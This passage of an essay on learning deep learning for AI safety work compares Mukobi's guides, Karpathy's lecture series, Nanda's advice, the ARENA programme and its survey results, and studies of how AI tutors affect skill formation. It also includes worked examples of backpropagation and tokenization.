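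Reinforcement learning was also becoming a less obvious specialisation. One reader of Mukobi's guide had just finished some reinforcement learning projects and had planned to replicate papers next, but asked whether to learn transformers first. Mukobi answered that a reinforcement learning specialist could still become a very employable research engineer, as Ziegler had, but that most new papers in the area seemed to include a transformer somewhere.

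### Mukobi's advice in 2024

By July 2024 Mukobi was recommending a much faster start. Posting as Gabe M, he published *ML Safety Research Advice* (2024), which begins its technical part with a 12-hour programme for people who know basic coding, calculus and linear algebra:

- Five hours of 3Blue1Brown's videos on linear algebra and neural networks.
- Three hours on backpropagation, most of it Karpathy's micrograd lecture.
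- Four hours on transformers and language models: an introductory talk and a lecture on building a GPT, both by Karpathy, and Jay Alammar's illustrated explanation of the transformer.

In the 2022 guide, a beginner reached transformers after four levels, or 400 to 800 hours. A beginner now reaches them in the ninth of 12 hours. The 2022 lists included only one of Karpathy's video lectures, as one of three options for a single exercise, while his lectures now take up five and a half of the 12 hours. Those hours cover little more than watching and reading, so they aren't enough for anyone to meet the goals of levels 4 and 5. But they let a newcomer see how a language model works before committing to a long course.

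After that, Gabe M suggests one or two classes. He now lists Stanford's CS 224N, on natural language processing, ahead of fast.ai, and includes no separate reinforcement learning course. He lists his own seven levels only among "other curricula that seem good", next to ARENA.

He also warns that it is easy to keep taking classes for too long, when people learn many more practical skills from manageable research projects with a good mentor or talented collaborators. When a reader asked how to find such people after a course or two, GabeM suggested classmates and graduate students, research fellowships such as MATS, online forums and local safety groups. He still recommends replicating papers, but only their key results, and he drops the minimum of five papers.

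His view of mathematics became more relaxed too. He repeats a remark that deep learning requires only the first chapter of a calculus textbook and the first five pages of a linear algebra textbook. His own list of useful fundamentals is longer and includes partial derivatives, the chain rule, eigenvectors and perhaps a couple of matrix decompositions.

The newest part of the advice is about AI that writes code. Mukobi expected engineering skills to matter less as these systems improved. A friend of his who hadn't studied computer science got into MATS in 2023 with good views on AI risk, had GPT-4 write most of the code for the experiments, and did very well. One success is weak evidence of the usual result, but coding systems have become far more capable since GPT-4. Mukobi still thought it useful to understand the fundamentals of deep learning, because researchers need that knowledge to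 decide which experiments to run.

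## Karpathy's lectures and the case for a short preparation

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI team, teaches bottom-up. His free lecture series, Neural Networks: Zero to Hero, starts with a program that handles single numbers and builds up to a working GPT in the seventh video. He asks for solid Python and introductory mathematics, such as knowing what a derivative is. He teaches through language models because he thinks most of what students learn from them carries over to other areas, such as computer vision. People moving into AI safety have a more direct reason to learn this way, because many of them will work on language models.

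### The eight lectures

| Lecture | Length | What students build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 25 min | micrograd, a small backpropagation engine |
| 2 | 1 h 57 min | A model that predicts the next character from the current one |
| 3 | 1 h 15 min | A network with a hidden layer that does the same job better |
| 4 | 1 h 55 min | Tools for checking the health of that network, and batch normalisation |
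| 5 | 1 h 55 min | Backpropagation through the whole network by hand |
| 6 | 56 min | A deeper, tree-shaped network similar to DeepMind's WaveNet |
| 7 | 1 h 56 min | A GPT |
| 8 | 2 h 13 min | The tokenizer that OpenAI's GPT models use |

The videos last about 14 and a half hours, an hour more than Part 1 of fast.ai's course. Typing out the code and fixing mistakes will take a good deal longer.

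micrograd remembers which operation produced each number and from which inputs, so it can work backwards from the result. One of the expressions in the first lecture is L = (ab + c)f, with a = 2, b = −3, c = 10 and f = −2. Going forwards, ab is −6, adding c gives 4, and multiplying by f gives L = −8.

The backward pass starts at the last step, which multiplied the sum, 4, by f, −2. The slope of L is therefore 4 with respect to f and −2 with respect to the sum. Addition passes a slope on unchanged, so c and the product ab both get −2. Multiplication gives each input the incoming slope times the other input, so the slope for a is −2 × −3 = 6 and the slope for b is −2 × 2 = −4. A student can check the slope for a by raising a from 2 to 2.001. L rises by 0.006 to −7.994, which is six times the change in a.

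If a number appears twice in an expression, the program has to add the slopes from both places. For L = a + a, the slope of L with respect to a is 2. A program that overwrites the first slope with the second will give 1, with no error message. Students who write micrograd themselves meet this kind of mistake early, in a program small enough to check by hand.

Lectures two through six develop a model that learns from a list of names and generates new ones. In the second, Karpathy counts how often each letter follows each other letter, then trains a small network that learns nearly the same probabilities. The fourth covers how to notice when training has gone wrong. There are 27 possible next characters (26 letters and a marker for the end of a name), so an untrained network should give each a probability of about 1/27, which makes the loss ln 27, or about 3.3. If the loss starts much higher,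 the network is assigning high probabilities to the wrong characters before it has seen any data, and the starting parameters need rescaling.

In the fifth lecture, students derive the gradients themselves instead of letting PyTorch compute them automatically. Some results are simple. For example, if the model gives the correct character a probability of 0.2, the slope of the loss with respect to that character's raw score is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so training pushes the score up. Karpathy thinks this exercise helps people debug modern networks with more confidence.

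In the GPT lecture, Karpathy assumes that viewers know next-character prediction and the basics of PyTorch, and he recommends watching his earlier lectures on language models first. Mukobi's 12-hour programme of 2024 skips those and goes straight from micrograd to the GPT lecture. That saves eight hours, but beginners will probably need to go back and watch the skipped lectures.

The last lecture covers byte pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair. In "hubbub" the pair "ub" occurs twice, so the first merge leaves h, ub, b, ub. Karpathy traces many odd failures of language models to tokenization. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, warns that giving a model text in the wrong token format can corrupt experimental results without anyone noticing, because the model's performance may drop only slightly.

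Karpathy marks the series as ongoing, and it has large gaps for safety work. Students don't implement reinforcement learning, fine-tune a model on human preferences, test a model for dangerous behaviour, study its internals or build an agent. But by the end they can write a transformer, which was Redwood's test.

### How short the preparation can be

Nanda has argued for years that newcomers prepare for too long. In a 2022 guide to the prerequisites for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs, Nanda and Smith called fast.ai a good introduction but "a fair bit more effort than is necessary". They suggested concentrating on Karpathy's first video instead.

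The rest of their list is short too. One goal for PyTorch is to fit a straight line to data on a GPU, and people can pick up the rest as they need it. The mathematics is mostly linear algebra, with some probability and the chain rule. They were strict only about the transformer. They asked readers to fill in a notebook that builds GPT-2, without copying and pasting, and to run its tests.

In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) made a similar case to physicists and mathematicians, who often think they have to master the theory first. He considers deep learning a much shallower field than theirs. He thinks first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin research, and that coding skill is a much more important prerequisite. His suggestions for practice include replicating papers and Nanda's guide to getting started. He also thinks people with little research experience should make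 finding the best possible mentor their main priority, even if the mentor works outside AI safety.

By September 2025 Nanda was advising learners to prepare for at most a month and then start research, whether or not they feel ready. In that month, they write a transformer from scratch and learn a few standard techniques. One is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which of them change the answer. Another is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from the model's internal values. Learners then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before moving on to research in sprints of a week or two.

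Nanda's reason is that a project shows people which gaps in their knowledge matter. Someone who studies first has to guess, and may spend months on papers or mathematics they never use.

But he assumes that readers already know basic Python and introductory machine learning, so his one-month limit applies only to study after a first course. If the month is full-time, it comes to about 160 hours, or 16 weeks of evenings at ten hours a week.

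Nanda's field, interpretability, is also unusually easy for beginners to start in. Many of its experiments use small pretrained models, need little computing power and produce results within minutes. Reinforcement learning experiments take longer and are harder to debug, so his advice may not apply to them.

The more serious worry is that beginners don't always notice what they are missing. Crashing code exposes a gap in their knowledge, but a flawed experiment that gives an exciting result does not. To guard against this, Nanda tells newcomers to treat every result as false until they have tried hard to disprove it, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know how such results usually go wrong. Even Ziegler later wished he had spent a little more time on concepts and mathematics.

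Nanda's case for a short preparation is still convincing for people who can already program and want to study existing models. They save time by skipping topics such as image models, older designs and most of the mathematics. But Nanda's advice includes writing a transformer, even though this is slow and fiddly.

### What ARENA adds

ARENA grew out of a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton and Redwood Research's boot camp. According to O'Rourke and McDougall, who reported on its second run in 2023, participants liked the chapter on transformers and interpretability best. Those who had come to learn RLHF or large-scale training were less satisfied, because ready-made libraries had hidden the details they needed to understand. The organisers decided to have later participants write more of that code from scratch.

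The in-person programme now takes four or five weeks in London, and the exercises are free online. For the run that began in October 2026, ARENA planned an optional week of fundamentals followed by four compulsory weeks:

- The fundamentals week covers PyTorch, convolutional and residual networks, optimisation, backpropagation and two kinds of image generator.
- In week 1, participants build and train their own transformer, then study its internals.
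- Week 2 is on reinforcement learning, from the plain policy gradient to PPO, RLHF and GRPO.
- In week 3, they write tests of what language models can and will do, and build agents.
- Week 4 is for a research project, usually a paper replication.

ARENA covers nearly everything that Karpathy's lectures leave out. It looks for applicants who write Python well and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They also have to pass a coding assessment and an interview. Successful applicants get about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but doesn't provide a stipend.

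Both cohorts earlier in 2026 rated their own skills out of 10 before and after the programme:

| | January–February | May–June |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants surveyed | 29 | 26 |
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
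| Evaluations of language models | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Estimated time to learn it all alone | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |

Participants felt they had learned a lot, but nobody tested them independently or compared them with applicants who studied elsewhere. One participant in the summer cohort thought that ARENA had not taught the material much faster than self-study would have, and that its main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

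The employment figures are harder to interpret. By the end of the summer programme, ARENA counted six participants with confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had their offers before it started. Six more were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of attending. In the winter cohort, four people were in hiring processes, one because of the programme. ARENA ran these surveys on the last day of each programme, too early to find out who eventually got a job. The summer participants also started from a strong position. Twelve had or were pursuing doctorates, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety.

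For most people, ARENA comes after a first course. Its organisers call it "not a true entry-level" programme, and the summer participants rated their ability to build a one-layer transformer at 6.6 out of 10 when they arrived. Even so, 25 of them took the optional fundamentals week, and on average they thought its contents would have taken 2.6 weeks to learn on their own.

Someone studying at home can use the material more flexibly. A strong programmer who knows the mathematics could start with ARENA's fundamentals chapter and watch Karpathy's lectures when an explanation is too brief. Others will probably find it easier to watch the lectures first. ARENA also runs a Slack group for people working through the exercises on their own.

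### What 80,000 Hours recommends now

Two 80,000 Hours pages show how the standard advice has changed. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a 2025 list of 67 resources, includes those the organisation's advisers recommend most often. Its courses include Karpathy's lectures, ARENA's curriculum, Hilton's curriculum and Google's machine learning course. It also includes Mukobi's seven levels, his 2024 advice, and advice from Nanda and Ngo. It does not include fast.ai or Spinning Up.

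In its longer career review, 80,000 Hours still suggests fast.ai among the introductory online courses and Spinning Up for reinforcement learning. The review doesn't mention Zero to Hero, although it links to an older Karpathy essay on reinforcement learning. Parts of it date from 2022 and 2023, so the list is probably the better guide to what advisers say now. The list isn't presented as complete, so its omission of fast.ai doesn't amount to advice against the course.

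The list also recommends the AI Alignment course from BlueDot Impact, which grew out of the AGI Safety Fundamentals programme. The course introduces alignment research, so it complements a machine learning course. Hilton's curriculum is a poor choice for most beginners working alone because, as the career review warns, it is probably very challenging without a mentor.

The review's most useful advice, which is similar to Olsson's, is to find out what a particular role requires before spending hundreds of hours on machine learning.

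### Learning with an AI tutor

Nanda tells newcomers to use language models constantly, but differently for studying and for research. A learner can give a model a paper and ask it for exercises, or explain an idea in their own words and ask what is wrong with the explanation. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests pretending that someone else wrote the explanation. For coding exercises such as ARENA's, he would let learners use a chatbot in the browser as a tutor, but not copy and paste. For research, he recommends AI coding tools and suggests rewriting the key experiments by hand if a model wrote most of the code.

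The best direct test of this advice is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised experiment on 52 professional programmers. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding bugs and understanding the library's concepts.

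The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on debugging. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. It saved so little time partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, published the average quiz scores for each pattern of use:

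| How participants used AI | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked one or two questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the bugs | 4 | 24% |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well as those without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

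The experiment resembles a switcher's situation in that more than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience and were learning something new. But the conditions were quite different, because participants were told to work as fast as possible and took the quiz straight afterwards, without having to write any code for it. Someone who spends months on a course has more reason to slow down and more time to forget. Current models are also much stronger than GPT-4o, so they might explain things better, but they also make it easier to hand over the whole exercise.

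Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to ordinary GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% without detectably lowering exam scores. Contractor and Reyes found in a trial with 211 people that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among those who had asked it to explain concepts.

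The hint experiment is the strongest support for Nanda's rule against copying, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the type of help at random. Applying its result to a first machine learning course is reasonable, although nobody has tested these rules on people learning to write a transformer.

### What to write by hand

AI models now write most of the code at leading AI companies, so typing speed and memory for PyTorch commands matter much less than when Ziegler prepared. But students have also learned to understand code by writing it. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) argues that university students still need a strong grasp of the concepts, but that AI increasingly does the routine coding through which they used to acquire it.

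Researchers need that understanding most when generated code runs without errors but gives the wrong answer. A GPT should use only earlier tokens to predict the next one. If the code leaves out the mask that hides later tokens, the model has access to the answers during training. Its loss falls very low, but it writes nonsense because there are no later tokens to use when it generates text. A person who has written attention once will be suspicious of the low loss, which someone who has only ever asked an AI for a transformer might report as a success.

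This suggests a fairly short list of things to write without help at least once: a small backpropagation engine, a training loop, an attention layer with its mask, and a complete transformer that passes tests. People who plan to work on reinforcement learning should add a policy gradient. Karpathy's lectures and ARENA's first chapters cover all of these except the policy gradient, which comes in ARENA's second week.

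Learners can use a coding agent from the start for plotting, file handling and scripts for renting computers. They can also have it write a second version of something they have already written, as long as they read the result. Given the quiz results, they should be more careful about delegating debugging. When an exercise fails, a learner could spend 20 minutes or so looking for the cause before asking a model for a hint about where to look.
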